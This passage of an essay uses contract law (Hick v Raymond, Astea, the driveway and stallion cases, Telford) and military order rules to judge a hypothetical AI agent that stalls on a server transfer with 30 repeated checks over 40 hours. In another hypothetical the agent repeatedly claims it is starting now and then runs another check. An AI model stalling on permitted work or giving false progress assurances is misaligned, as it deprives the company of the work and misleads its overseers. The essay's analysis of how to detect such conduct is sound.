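Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve need not take every piece of the apple if she makes a single decision about the whole. But if she decides piece by piece, cannot bind herself to a plan and is sure that her present choice won't influence later ones, they hold that reason requires her to take each piece. They blame the outcome on her inability to bind herself, and they reject the idea that a series of rational choices can be irrational as a whole. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that a decision rule should not be excused just because it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

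That dispute is about whether the person choosing is rational, but a principal wants to know whether an agent has done the job. Even if all of Eve's choices were rational, she is outside the Garden. Likewise, all 30 of the server agent's checks could be rational and the company would still not have the result it asked for. Having a good reason for each check defends the agent against a charge of poor reasoning, but does not show that it complied. Whether it also defends the agent against a charge of refusal depends partly on whether refusal requires intention.

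A software agent can also often bind itself to a plan, which Eve cannot do. She can resolve to stop after a million pieces, but she will then have the same reason to take another. The server agent may be able to schedule the transfer to start at hour 10 without any further decision. If its tools do not allow that, it can tell the company when it will start, so that the company can check.

A single omission may make no difference to whether a standing order is carried out. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on an endless series of occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He always says "0" and wins nothing. In their view, Fred was irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" but did not. An agent told to back up the records from time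 to time is in a similar position, because skipping today's backup never breaks the order by itself.

A reviewer who accepts each of the 30 checks should therefore ask what would happen if the agent kept acting on the same reasons. If its reason for waiting at hour 40 would be just as good at every later hour, it will never start the transfer. Waiting for a security team's approval is different, because the approval would end the wait. This test can identify a reason that would justify waiting forever, but it cannot determine when the agent should have stopped waiting. In the numerical example, a discount, a deadline or a decision about how much was enough determined when to stop, and the company's command contained none of these.

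## Reasonable time when no time was set

When a contract gives no date for performance, courts require performance within a reasonable time for that particular job. A command to an AI agent is not a contract, because the agent is not a legal person and cannot owe the company anything. The rule therefore applies to the server job only by analogy, unless the company has a contract with the firm that supplies the agent. But courts have been deciding for more than a century what evidence shows that an undated job has taken too long, and a company looking at a 40-hour trace needs the same kind of evidence.

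### How the law fills a missing date

Section 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that almost every US state has enacted, covers sales of goods with no set date. New York's version, *Absence of Specific Time Provisions; Notice of Termination* (New York State Senate, 2014), provides that the time for delivery or any other action "shall be a reasonable time" if the parties have not agreed on one. Under the official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own version, a reasonable time depends on what is acceptable commercial conduct given the "nature, purpose and circumstances" of the action. If trade custom or the parties' earlier dealings imply a definite time, that time counts as agreed. A company whose transfers have always run overnight may mean "by morning" when it gives no deadline.

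Section 204 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, has a broader rule, which a court opinion on cite.case.law quotes. When the parties have made a contract but have not agreed on a term essential to their rights and duties, the court supplies a term that is reasonable in the circumstances. The rule covers price and quality as well as time. In *Restatement Second. Omitted Terms and Contract Method*, Speidel used it as the core idea for studying the whole Restatement.

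For international sales, Article 33 of the UN sales convention (CISG) requires the seller to deliver on the date or within the period the contract fixes or, if it fixes neither, within a reasonable time after the contract was made. Lu (2000) finds in a thesis that the UCC, the Restatement and the CISG all fill gaps in contracts with standards of reasonableness.

What counts as a reasonable time varies widely with the job. *Open Terms Relating to Time in Contracts for the Sale of Goods* (Howard, 1973) reports one case where ten days was reasonable for a car the dealer had to order in a particular colour, and another where four months was reasonable for a piano the seller had to build. The time is usually short if the goods are ready when the parties make the contract, and it is shorter for fruit than for furniture. Howard argues that if the seller knows the buyer must finish a job for someone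 else by a certain date, a reasonable time is one that lets the buyer do so. The customer records are on the old server and ready to copy, so a reasonable time is probably short. If the agent can see that payroll will need them on Monday, a reasonable time probably ends on Monday at the latest.

### The dock strike

In *Hick v Raymond and Reid* (1893), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether a reasonable time gets longer when something outside a party's control stops the work. According to isurv's summary, *Hick v Raymond & Reid*, a ship had brought grain to London under documents that set no date for unloading. A dockworkers' strike delayed the consignees, who were receiving the grain and had to unload it, and the shipowner sued.

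The shipowner argued that a reasonable time was the time unloading would take in ordinary circumstances, and that the consignees should be liable for any further delay because they had to supply the labour. The consignees replied that it was the time unloading should take in the actual circumstances, provided that they had not caused those circumstances.

The consignees won. Lord Herschell wrote that there is "no such thing as a reasonable time in the abstract". Even ordinary circumstances differ between ports and between summer and winter, and bad weather can last so long that it becomes extraordinary. Under the shipowner's test, a court would have to decide on which day the weather stopped being ordinary. Herschell therefore held that the time depends on "the circumstances which actually exist", as long as the late party did not cause or contribute to the delay. Lord Watson added that the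 rule applies to contracts generally. A party can meet its obligation even after a long delay if the causes were beyond its control and it "has neither acted negligently nor unreasonably".

An outside cause excuses only the delay that a party acting reasonably could not have avoided. If the network fails for 6 hours during the server transfer, the agent gets 6 more hours, but no extra time for the 10 hours it then takes to notice that the network is back.

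Mr Justice Blackburn took a stricter view in *Ford v Cotesworth* (1868). He said that someone whose performance depends entirely on himself is liable even if an unforeseen cause stops him from finishing within a reasonable time. Howard disagrees and, citing Lord Watson, argues that courts should consider every outside event up to the date of the proceedings. Under Blackburn's rule, the agent's side would bear the risk of the network failure.

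With an AI agent, it is also harder to say which causes of delay are outside ones. If the harness loses the result of a copy, the model could not have prevented it. But the company was relying on the model and the harness together. If each counted as an outside cause for the other, neither would ever be late. It makes more sense to treat them as one party and count only things like the company's own network or a hosting provider as outside causes.

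### The call-centre software

The English case *Astea (UK) Ltd v Time Group Ltd* (2003) is closer to the server job because it concerned software. According to *Astea (UK) Limited v Timegroup Limited*, an account by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Time made and sold personal computers and ran a call centre. It decided to replace its old system with an accounts package, a sales package it wrote itself, and a package from Astea to manage service and repairs. Astea also had to link its package to the other two.

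The July 2000 contract gave 1 August as the go-live date, although the parties had already agreed to move it to 1 September. The date then slipped to 30 October and then to 6 November. Astea installed the linking software in mid-November, and Time led the testing with help from Astea's staff. On 6 March 2001, with the system still not live, Time suggested suspending the work while it decided whether to continue. It then refused to pay Astea's outstanding invoices, and Astea sued.

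By the trial, both sides agreed that Astea had a duty to finish within a reasonable time. CMS's *Clarification on what constitutes 'Reasonable time' for performance*, another law firm's note, traces that duty to the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, which adds it to contracts for services. Time argued that this period had ended by 6 March, more than seven months after the contract.

Judge Richard Seymour took account of five factors, and added that the list was not complete:

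- any estimate that the performing party gave of how long it would take
- whether it exceeded the estimate, and in what circumstances
- whether the other party had to take part, either by helping with the work or by being ready to receive it
- whether third parties had to cooperate
- what exactly caused the delay

Astea had exceeded its estimates, but most of the known causes lay elsewhere. Time had been slow to choose hardware, to provide information about its data and to pay. Its other two packages had serious problems, and it was in a dispute with the supplier of the accounts package. Some of Astea's staff had also been ill. The judge held that Astea had not exceeded a reasonable time, particularly because Time could not have received the linking software before 30 October anyway and Astea's staff had been willing and helpful throughout the testing.

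The judge also placed the burden of proof on Time, the party alleging unreasonable delay, as Lord Herschell had in *Hick*. Time called no expert to say how long such a project should take. It argued that Astea had assigned too few staff to meet its own estimate, but the judge did not accept this. Missing an estimate does not prove that a supplier took unreasonably long, because the estimate shows what the supplier expected.

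Seymour described the test as "a broad consideration, with the benefit of hindsight". The court looks back from the moment when one party says time has run out and considers everything known to have happened by then. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in a 2005 dispute over design drawings for a nuclear waste plant. isurv's *Shawton Engineering v DGP International Ltd* summarizes the test as a reasonable time in all the circumstances, judged when the question arises.

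American courts may judge from an earlier moment. In *Excelsior Mining Company v. Willson* (1944), the Arkansas Supreme Court looked mainly to what the parties had intended and expected when they made the contract. In January 1943, Willson had agreed to buy up to 1,200 tons of chats, a gravel-like mining waste, and to haul it away. The contract set no date. The mining company's president testified that Willson had promised to begin within two weeks and had then said several times that he would soon be able to start. Nearly five months later, Willson had moved none of the chats, and the growing pile was in the way. He had tried to sell them only to the state highway department, which would not take them without further processing. When a lawyer asked how much longer the company should have waited, Willson said he hadn't given that any thought.

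The court held that a reasonable time had passed. Like Astea, Willson depended on a third party, but he could have looked for another buyer, whereas Astea could not choose another supplier for Time's accounts package. An agent that waits for one tool to respond when another would do the same job is more like Willson than Astea.

The two viewpoints lead to the same answer for the server job as long as nothing unexpected happens. If the network fails for a day, a court judging in hindsight takes the failure into account, while a court that considered only the expectations at hour 0 might not. Judging in hindsight is fairer to a careful agent, but the agent then cannot know its exact time limit when it starts.

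### A time limit for the server job

The five factors can produce a range of hours for the server job. Suppose the company gave the agent access at the start and the network worked throughout.

The agent gave no time estimate. An agreed estimate would have been the best starting point, because under the official comment to another UCC section, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a time fixed by fair agreement is the strongest evidence of what is reasonable. Without one, the company can use comparable jobs, half of which finish within 4 hours and nine in ten within 10. The limit cannot be 4 hours, because half of these jobs would then be late. A job that runs past 10 hours has taken longer than nine in ten of them and needs an explanation, so the lower end of the range is 10 hours.

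There is no estimate to exceed, but the company can still ask why the job has taken longer than 10 hours. Because a mistake with customer records could be damaging, the agent should have time to recover from one serious failure. In a bad case, a slow transfer runs for 10 hours, fails at the end and has to start again, so the upper end is 20 hours. This is generous, because some of the comparable jobs probably also included failed copies.

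The company had to have the new server ready and give the agent access. It did both at the start, so the agent needed no extra time for this.

No third party had to cooperate. If a hosting provider had stopped the work for 5 hours, both ends of the range would increase by 5 hours.

The agent's own checks caused the delay. Suppose the first three confirmed that the new server had enough space, the formats matched and a backup existed. At one check every 80 minutes, these took 4 hours, which the range already allows for. The other 27 would justify more time only if the agent had found something that needed attention.

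The defensible range is therefore 10 to 20 hours. Before hour 10, the company has no good case that the agent has taken too long. After hour 20, the agent has failed to comply unless an outside cause explains the extra time. Between those hours, whether the agent has failed to comply depends on the trace. At hour 40, the agent has taken twice the upper limit.

The 20 hours give the company a maximum, which it could not get from the trace alone. The company can also use that figure to work out the latest start time for a transfer. A typical 4-hour transfer has to start by hour 16 to finish in time, and a 10-hour transfer by hour 10.

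The range depends on which jobs the company uses for comparison. If most of the jobs that took more than 10 hours involved very large databases, and this database is also very large, the company should compare it only with other jobs on very large databases. Setting the threshold at the slowest one in twenty instead of the slowest one in ten would also raise both ends of the range. But the company would have better evidence than Time had. Pinsent Masons suggest that an expert could have told the court how long the technical work should take, and the figures for comparable jobs do much the same. The agent's side would then have good reason to produce evidence of an outside cause, especially if only its own logs could show one.

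### When the company is slow to grant access

The range of reasonable times moves if the company causes part of the delay. How far it moves depends on when the agent asked for access and what work it could have done while waiting.

| Circumstances | Hours added | Reasonable time |
|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | 0 | 10–20 hours |
| Agent asks at once, gets access at hour 12, can do nothing before then | 12 | 22–32 hours |
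| Same, but it could have done 3 hours of the work while waiting | 9 | 19–29 hours |
| Agent first asks at hour 8, gets access at hour 12 | 4 | 14–24 hours |
| Agent asks at once, gets access at hour 30, can do nothing before then | 30 | 40–50 hours |

In the fourth row, the company took only 4 hours to respond. The agent caused the first 8 hours of waiting, so those hours do not count in its favour under Lord Herschell's condition. In the last row, an agent that had moved no records by hour 40 would only just have reached the lower end of the range. The company could not yet say the time had run out, but it could ask why the agent had not started copying in the last 10 hours.

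Howard reports that some courts have gone further where delivery requires the buyer's cooperation. They have dropped the reasonable-time requirement altogether and instead required both sides to use reasonable diligence. Applying that standard to the server job would mean looking less at the total number of hours and more at what the agent did in the hours when it could work.

According to the UCC comment that the D.C. Council publishes, if both sides let a reasonable time pass in silence, a court may treat their conduct as having extended that time. The agent's side could therefore argue that the company never complained, but this argument is weak if the company saw only a message that the job was in progress, because it had no reason to complain.

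### The military default

US military law, by contrast, requires a service member to carry out an order at once unless its wording or context permits or calls for a delay. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints this rule from the Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for US military trials. The Semper Admin Portal, a guide to military administration, lists the Manual's 2024 edition as current.

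The Manual's 1984 edition, by contrast, allowed a reasonable delay if a command indicated no time expressly or by implication, according to the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals in *United States v. Jenkins* (1996). Circumstances could still make an order urgent. In *Jenkins*, a battalion commander told a shouting marine three times to leave his office. The court held that the command implicitly required immediate compliance, and that leaving after the third order was no defence.

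The current rule comes from the courts. In *United States v. Wilson* (U.S. Army Court of Military Review, 1984), a lieutenant ordered a soldier to ride as assistant driver on a truck. The soldier refused three times, and the truck left with someone else after 30 minutes to an hour of preparation. The soldier cited decisions from 1954 and 1974 to argue that the law allowed a reasonable time to comply and that the lieutenant had withdrawn the order before that time ran out. The court declined to follow those decisions and adopted a rule from a 1982 naval case, worded almost identically to the one now in the Manual. The Manual's rule therefore changed at some point between the 1984 and 2024 editions.

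*Wilson* also explains how the rule applies to a task that needs preparation. The soldier had to begin preparing at once, but he did not have to be on the road yet. The server agent began its checks immediately, so at hour 1 it would have complied even with the military rule. Once it finished the three necessary checks at hour 4, it had no further reason to wait, so under the military rule it would have been in violation from then on, 6 hours before the contract range begins.

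The military rule suits AI agents in one respect, since a company usually gives an agent a command because it wants the work to begin, while a supplier may have to fit a new order around work for other customers. But the rule sets no limit for finishing. An agent that started copying at hour 4 and copied one record a day would satisfy it for years. The rule could also encourage an agent to skip useful checks, unless those checks count as preparation. The two rules therefore work better together, with the military rule for starting useful work and the contract rule for finishing it.

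Even the military rule does not treat every late start as a refusal. The Manual defines wilful disobedience as "an intentional defiance of authority" and excludes failures due to heedlessness or forgetfulness, which may fall under a different article. Outside wartime, the maximum confinement for wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer is five years, compared with six months for failing to obey an ordinary lawful order. Delay can therefore establish that a soldier or an agent failed to comply in time, but proving defiance requires other evidence.

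### Vague standards, fast machines and slow habits

The reasonable-time rule can fairly be called vague. The American contracts scholar Arthur Corbin, whom Howard quotes, conceded that the standard is "itself indefinite" but thought it "practically workable". *Excelsior* supports Corbin, since the Arkansas court could tell that five months was too long without identifying the last reasonable day. In the server job, the uncertainty is mostly about the hours between 10 and 20.

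Vagueness is a bigger problem for the agent than for a judge, because the agent has to decide before it knows how things will turn out. The agent can reduce the problem by giving an estimate at the start and revising it when something changes. The UCC comment likewise favours using notice or negotiation to make an uncertain time certain. If the agent had told the company to expect the records within 8 hours, both sides would have had an estimate to work from.

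Machine speed raises a different difficulty. Merchants have had generations to learn how long a shipment of grain should take, but there is no comparable custom for AI agents, and any custom that formed might soon be out of date. The rule does not depend on custom, though. In the piano case, the instrument differed from the usual orders, and the court could still decide that four months was reasonable. The work itself often sets a minimum. If the customer records fill 1.8 terabytes and the connection carries one gigabit per second, copying them takes 4 hours however fast the model is:

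1.8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 14,400 seconds = 4 hours.

Planning and checks can take less time with a faster model, so a limit based on how long a human engineer would need for them would be too lenient. If a check needs only a minute of computing, the agent's side should be able to explain why it ran only once every 80 minutes.

The hardest objection is that the comparable jobs may all have been done by the same type of agent, one that habitually stalls. The method used above would then allow these agents more time the more often they stalled. For example, if nine in ten of their transfers finish within 60 hours, the method would give a range of 60 to 120 hours, and a 40-hour delay would look normal.

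The law has a partial answer. The UCC comment sets the standard as acceptable commercial conduct, and a common practice can still be unacceptable. Lord Herschell's condition also excludes delay that the late party caused. The company should therefore remove the hours in which an agent repeated checks for no reason before it uses past jobs as a benchmark. If 50 of the 60 hours went to such checks, the benchmark would fall back to 10 hours. The company can also compare the agent with a simple copying script or a human engineer.

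But the objection is still partly right, because accepting past delays can affect how much time the law considers reasonable. The parties' earlier dealings can imply a time limit, which silence can then extend. A company that had accepted 60-hour transfers for a year without complaint would struggle to call the next one late at hour 20, unless it had first told the agent that it now expected faster transfers.

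## When delay shows that a party will not perform

By hour 40, the server agent has taken twice as long as the company could reasonably allow, so it has failed to comply. It has not necessarily refused, because someone can be very late and still mean to do the work. Contract law makes a similar distinction. A party repudiates a contract when its words or conduct show that it will not or cannot perform. This can happen before the party's time has run out, and the other party may then end the contract at once and claim damages.

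### Unwillingness, inability and ruinous delay

Section 250 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts describes two ways to repudiate a contract, and ALB Law Firm's *Rules Governing Anticipatory Repudiation of Contracts* reproduces the wording that New York's courts use. A party can state that it will commit a breach serious enough to give the other party "a claim for damages for total breach", or it can commit "a voluntary affirmative act" that leaves it unable, or apparently unable, to avoid such a breach. According to an appeal court's opinion on the New York Courts website, the party must also communicate its position unequivocally.

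The server agent would repudiate by statement if it wrote that it would not move the records, and by act if it deleted the only credentials that let it write to the new server. Running a 31st check is neither kind of repudiation, since the agent can still copy the records afterwards.

The UCC's rule for sales of goods is broader. Its official comment, in the D.C. Code, treats an action as repudiation if it either makes performance impossible or "demonstrates a clear determination not to continue with performance". In English law, the test is whether a reasonable person in the other party's position would infer from a party's conduct that it "no longer intends to be bound" by the contract. This test comes from the textbook *Chitty on Contracts*, which Lewison quotes in *Telford Homes (Creekside) Limited v Ampurius Nu Homes Holdings Limited* (2013).

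This test is easier to apply to an AI agent whose internal state its principal cannot observe, because nobody has to discover what the party privately thought. But the reasonable person must know the background. In *Durkan Estates Limited v Wallace Estates Limited* (2026), Mr Justice Constable wrote that a court must consider all the circumstances that bear on the party's intention, assessed objectively.

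A party's conduct can show that it is unable or unwilling to perform. The legal journal Hearsay quotes a November 2024 judgment of Western Australia's Court of Appeal that covers both: "an unwillingness or an inability to render substantial performance". In 2025, the Court of Appeal in Victoria found that the buyer in a land sale had repudiated the contract. Moray & Agnew's *Thousand Hills Property Pty Ltd v LBA Capital Pty Ltd*, a note by the seller's lawyers, highlights the buyer's explicit admissions that it could not afford to settle. The other party can act on such an admission immediately. Alexi's *the law of renunciation* reproduces a passage in which the English judge Patrick Devlin said that the other party need not prove that the inability would have lasted until performance was due.

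Repudiation therefore covers inability as well as refusal. If the server agent reports that it has no permission to write to the new server, the company can give the job to someone else, but it has no reason to call the agent unwilling.

A delay can also become so long that it defeats the purpose of the contract, whatever the late party intends. In *Universal Cargo Carriers Corporation v Citati* (1957), shipowners cancelled a charter because the charterer had provided no cargo. A charterer that keeps a ship waiting normally pays an agreed daily sum, called demurrage. Devlin held that "a party to a contract may not purchase indefinite delay by paying damages", so at some point the owners could leave. The arbitrator thought they could leave after a reasonable time, but Devlin held that they had to wait longer, until the delay was long enough to frustrate the charter.

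A job with no deadline therefore has two limits. Once a reasonable time has passed, the late party is in breach and owes compensation for any loss. The other party can end the contract because of the delay alone only when the delay has defeated the contract's purpose. For the server job, the first limit is hour 20 at the latest, but the second depends on why the company wanted the records moved. If it needed them only for an audit that ended at hour 30, the second limit has passed too. If it plans to retire the old server some time next year, the second limit has not passed at 40 hours. Passing either limit does not show whether the agent was willing to do the job.

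### The driveway

On June 13, 1989, James Decker hired Wholesale Sand & Gravel to do earthwork on his land in Bowdoin, Maine, including a gravel driveway. The contract set no completion date. The company's president, Carl Goodenow, believed he had 90 days, but he told Decker the driveway would take a week.

The following weekend, the company's bulldozer sank into wet ground, and a backhoe had to pull it out. The weekend after that, the crew hauled out mud and brought in gravel. Goodenow then decided to wait for the ground to dry, because working on wet ground would cost much more than the contract price. The company removed its equipment.

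Decker phoned on July 12 to say that he needed the driveway urgently, and Goodenow said he would "get right on it". A week later nothing had happened. Decker gave him one more week, and Goodenow repeated the promise. On July 28, Decker called to end the contract. Goodenow said he would be at the site the next day, so Decker gave him a last chance. Goodenow did not come, and Decker hired another contractor. The company sued.

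The trial court found that 60 days was a reasonable time for the work. Decker gave up after about 46 days, so the company was not yet late. The court still found that it had repudiated the contract, and Maine's highest court agreed by five votes to two. Roberts (1993), in *Wholesale Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Decker*, wrote for the majority that a repudiation must be "definite, unequivocal, and absolute", but that conduct can amount to one. The company had removed its equipment and not returned, and Goodenow had broken his word three times, the last time knowing that he would lose the job. Decker could reasonably conclude that the company would never finish.

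Chief Justice Wathen, joined by Justice Clifford, found no words or conduct that distinctly showed a refusal. In his view, the parties had merely disagreed about how much time the company had, and the company clearly expected to do the work once conditions allowed.

The dissent has a point about the wet ground, which the majority mentions in its facts but not in its reasoning. A contractor waiting for mud to dry has a good reason to stay away. But Goodenow could have told Decker that the site was still too wet, and instead he promised to be there the next day. He could have come to look at the site even if it was wet. His last broken promise is better evidence of unwillingness than the six weeks of delay, because keeping it depended only on him.

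### The stallion

In January 1965, H. B. Taylor, a racehorse breeder, contracted to have the stallion Fleet Nasrullah breed with two of his mares in 1966, for $3,500 each. In October 1965, the stallion's owners sold him for $1 million, sent him to Kentucky and wrote to Taylor that he was "released" from his reservations. After Taylor's lawyer demanded that they honor the contracts and threatened to sue, the owners arranged for the breeding to take place in Kentucky.

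The buyers had meanwhile divided the stallion into more than 30 shares, each with a right to breed one mare a season, and the shareholders had first choice of dates. Taylor's mares arrived in January 1966, but both were pregnant and could not breed until they foaled. The first, Sunday Slippers, foaled in April. Taylor's agent tried to book the stallion for each of her next three fertile periods, in April, May and June. Each time, a shareholder had already reserved the dates, and the booking office told him to keep in touch. The second mare, Sandy Fork, foaled on June 5 and got a booking for June 14, which the office cancelled the day before because a shareholder wanted the date. Taylor had both mares bred to another stallion, a Kentucky Derby winner, and then sued.

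The trial judge concluded that the owners "were just giving him the runaround" and did not intend to perform, and awarded Taylor about $103,000 in damages before interest. California's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment in *Taylor v. Johnston* (1975). Justice Sullivan divided the owners' conduct into two parts. The first, the letter of October 1965, was a clear repudiation. But Taylor had not accepted it as ending the contracts, and the owners withdrew it by arranging the breeding in Kentucky, so it no longer counted as a repudiation.

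The remaining question was whether the postponements in 1966 amounted to repudiation. Taylor's agent admitted in evidence that nobody had ever said the mares would not be bred. Sullivan held that, without a clear refusal in words, conduct amounts to repudiation only if the party "puts it out of his power to perform". The stallion was still in Kentucky and breeding, and each mare would have been fertile at least once more before the season ended. Giving the shareholders priority made performance harder and perhaps doubtful, but not impossible. Even if improper, this was at most a partial breach, not serious enough to end the contracts.

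### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Driveway | Stallion |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 60 days, as a reasonable time | The year 1966, or at least its breeding season |
| Time left when the other party gave up | About two weeks | At least one more fertile period for each mare |
| Last failure | Contractor did not come to the site | Booking office cancelled one date |
| Explanation for it | None recorded | A shareholder had priority |
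| Assurances | Three promises to start or return, all broken | Repeated assurances that the breeding would happen |
| Trial court | Repudiation | Repudiation |
| Appeal | Upheld, 5–2 | Reversed unanimously |

The facts explain some of the difference. The contractor had left, whereas the booking office kept taking calls and gave a reason for every postponement. Taylor had also caused much of the delay, since his mares were pregnant when they arrived. Sandy Fork could not have bred before June 14, so the owners' only failure towards her was a single cancellation. Taylor's agent didn't ask for another date, although Decker had called three times.

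The courts also applied different rules. The Roberts court considered what Decker could reasonably conclude from the contractor's conduct, while the Sullivan court considered whether the owners could still perform. Decker would probably have lost under the Sullivan rule, because the contractor never said that it would not do the work and could have brought its bulldozer back any day in the remaining two weeks. He would have had to argue that the contractor's conduct was equivalent to an express refusal even though it could still perform, a possibility the Sullivan court left open.

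How Taylor would have done in Maine is harder to guess. His facts were weaker than Decker's, but a trial judge had found that the owners did not intend to perform, and Maine's highest court had accepted such a finding in Decker's case. So the choice of rule probably decided the driveway case, while the outcome of the stallion case was uncertain under either rule.

The California rule would excuse almost any stalling until the time ran out. An agent that only runs checks never loses the ability to do the job, so it would never repudiate by conduct, even if it answered every enquiry with a false promise to begin. Under the Maine rule, people can identify such stalling early, but they have to judge whether the promises and the silence amount to a refusal, and two of Maine's seven judges read the same record differently from the rest.

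### A landlord who would perform when it suited

In *Laurinda v Capalaba Park* (1989), a landlord agreed to give a shop tenant a lease that the tenant could register, then let months pass while the tenant's solicitors asked for it. The landlord did not deny its obligations, but the High Court of Australia held that it had repudiated the agreement because its conduct showed that it would complete the lease only when convenient.

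The case matters for stalling because the landlord may well have meant to complete the lease one day. Under the Australian test that Hearsay quotes, a party also repudiates a contract if it intends to perform "only in a manner substantially inconsistent with the party's obligations". A party that promised to do something within a reasonable time, with no fixed date, rejects a term of the deal if it treats this as a promise to do it at its own convenience.

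Taylor's mares also had to wait for other people's convenience, but his contracts gave the owners a whole season, which had not ended. Laurinda's landlord had no such period to rely on. The server agent's position is closer to the landlord's, since the company set no date and a reasonable time has passed. If the agent's messages showed that it would move the records when it judged the moment right, whatever the company's needs, the company could call that refusal without proving that the agent meant never to move them.

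### Long delays that were not repudiation

In each of two English cases, the trial judge held that a developer's delay was a repudiation. The Court of Appeal reversed both decisions in 2013.

In October 2008, the developer Telford agreed to build four blocks in south-east London, where an investor, Ampurius, would receive 999-year leases of the commercial units. Telford promised to work with due diligence and to use reasonable endeavours to finish two blocks by 21 July 2010 and the other two by 28 February 2011. Telford stopped work on the second pair in June 2009, after the financial crisis reduced demand for the flats above the commercial units.

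Telford told Ampurius that it hoped to resume work in March 2010, but the funding did not come through. It later gave January 2011 as the date. In September 2010, after persuading its bank to release the money sooner, Telford said that work would resume on 4 October, and it did. Ampurius did not know that work had resumed. Its solicitor had asked in writing whether work had started, but Telford had not answered, and nobody from Ampurius had visited the site. On 22 October, Ampurius terminated the contract.

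The trial judge held that Telford had repudiated by the end of 2009, when the stoppage was already long and had no foreseeable end. On appeal, Lewison thought the trial judge had made two errors, and the other two appeal judges agreed with him.

The judge had not looked closely enough at what Ampurius stood to lose. It was buying 999-year leases, and a delay of about a year took very little away from them. Ampurius accepted that the delay up to the termination had caused it no actual loss. Its extra financing costs would have been about £100,000 on a purchase worth more than £8 million, and damages could have covered them. Following earlier cases, Lewison asked whether the delay had deprived Ampurius of "substantially the whole benefit" of the contract. Some judges had asked only whether a party had lost a substantial part of the benefit, but Ampurius failed that test too.

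The judge had also chosen the wrong date. A court has to look at the position when the other party terminates, including any steps the late party has taken to put things right. By 22 October, work had been under way for two and a half weeks, with what Lewison called "boots and shovels on the ground". Lord Justice Tomlinson added that if the breach was serious because it was uncertain whether work would resume, it stopped being serious once that uncertainty ended.

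Ampurius argued separately that Telford had shown an intention not to perform. This also failed because Telford had repeatedly said that it would finish the project, had tried hard to find the money and was building. It had missed one hoped-for restart date. Goodenow had also given assurances, but he controlled whether he went to the site, whereas Telford was waiting for a bank.

Comparing the delay only with the length of the lease can be misleading. A 50-year delay would take up only 5% of a 999-year lease, but any investor would consider it serious. Lewison also asked what loss the delay had caused, whether money could make up for it and whether the late party would resume. Given the answers to those questions, a contract can survive even a serious interruption, as it did in a leading case from 1961 that he discusses. A ship chartered for 24 months had already lost about 5 weeks because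 of an incompetent engine-room crew, and repairs would take about 15 more. Although the charterers lost roughly a fifth of the charter period, the courts held that they had no right to end the charter.

The second appeal, *Urban I v Ayres*, involved a contract with no completion date. According to Estates Gazette's *Urban I (Blonk Street) Ltd v Ayres and another*, a couple agreed in January 2007 to buy a 125-year lease of a flat under construction in Sheffield for £172,950. The developer expected to finish by December 2008 but later revised this to February 2009. The buyers' mortgage offer, for 90% of the price, expired at the end of December, and the lender would not renew it. In March 2009, the buyers wrote to end the contract, citing unreasonable delay. The developer finished the building in July.

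The Court of Appeal accepted that the developer had to finish within a reasonable time, but found that this period had not ended before February 2009. When the buyers wrote their letter, the unreasonable delay had therefore lasted at most one month, which was trivial compared with a 125-year lease. Losing their mortgage was serious because they could not pay without it, but they had lost it before the developer was late, so the breach had not caused the loss.

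The buyers could also have served a notice to complete, which would have fixed a final date. According to Inner Temple Library's *Urban I (Blonk Street) Ltd v Ayres and another* (2013), the court held that without such a notice they could terminate for delay only once it went "to the root of the contract". The court also accepted that a developer might show that it had no intention of carrying out the contract, but this developer had been trying to finish throughout.

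English courts still apply these principles, as the High Court did in *Durkan* on 30 July 2026. A developer had agreed in July 2024 to repair safety defects in a converted office block in Croydon by 19 September 2025. The building's owner, Wallace, was under a tribunal order to have the defects repaired by 31 May 2025. When the tribunal refused to extend its deadline in late June 2025, nobody had yet applied for the regulatory approval that the repairs needed. Two days after the refusal, Wallace terminated the agreement. It asked the High Court to rule without a trial that the developer had repudiated it.

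The developer's witnesses said that both sides had stopped treating the September date as real and had worked instead to a 68-week programme that would start when the regulator approved the plans. They also blamed Wallace for some of the delay. Constable held that the first point needed a trial, and that the seriousness of the delay probably did too, because it depended on the reasons for the delay. Wallace pointed out that its directors risked committal proceedings, which can lead to prison, for missing the tribunal's deadline. Constable replied that this made the time more important but did not change the test.

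*Durkan* shows that a company's urgent need does not turn another party's delay into refusal. If payroll runs on Monday and the agent has not moved the records, the company has suffered a serious loss, but it still needs evidence that the agent was unwilling to move them before it can call the delay a refusal.

### Signs that a party is refusing

The best evidence of refusal is a clear statement, such as the letter that released Taylor from his reservations. A deliberate act that destroys the party's ability to perform is also strong evidence. Neither is likely in a case of stalling, where the agent stays able to act and never says no.

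The driveway case supports a finding of refusal when the party has left the work and repeatedly broken specific promises to return to it. The promises matter more if the party could have kept them without anyone's help and knew the consequences of breaking them. Suppose the company asks the server agent at hours 12, 20 and 30 when the transfer will begin, and each time the agent answers that it is starting now and then runs another check. This would be much stronger evidence than the same checks without the promises, because the agent would have contradicted its own words three times. The agent in the example has made no such promises, so the company doesn't have this kind of evidence at hour 40.

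Laurinda's landlord had a settled practice of performing only at its own convenience. Such a practice is another sign that a party will not perform, and it does not depend on broken promises. To find it in a trace, a reviewer would look for a transfer that the agent could have started, a company that wanted it started, and no reason for the delay except the agent's own preference.

Courts have also rejected several signs that can look persuasive to someone who has been waiting. The length of a delay does not show unwillingness. Telford's second pair of blocks stood idle for more than a year while Telford looked for money. A missed forecast is weak evidence when the forecast depended on someone else, as Telford's did on its bank. A series of postponements is weak evidence if each has a reason and the party could still perform in time, although a court in Maine might take it more seriously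 than one in California. A strong feeling of getting the runaround is not enough either, even if the trial judge shares it.

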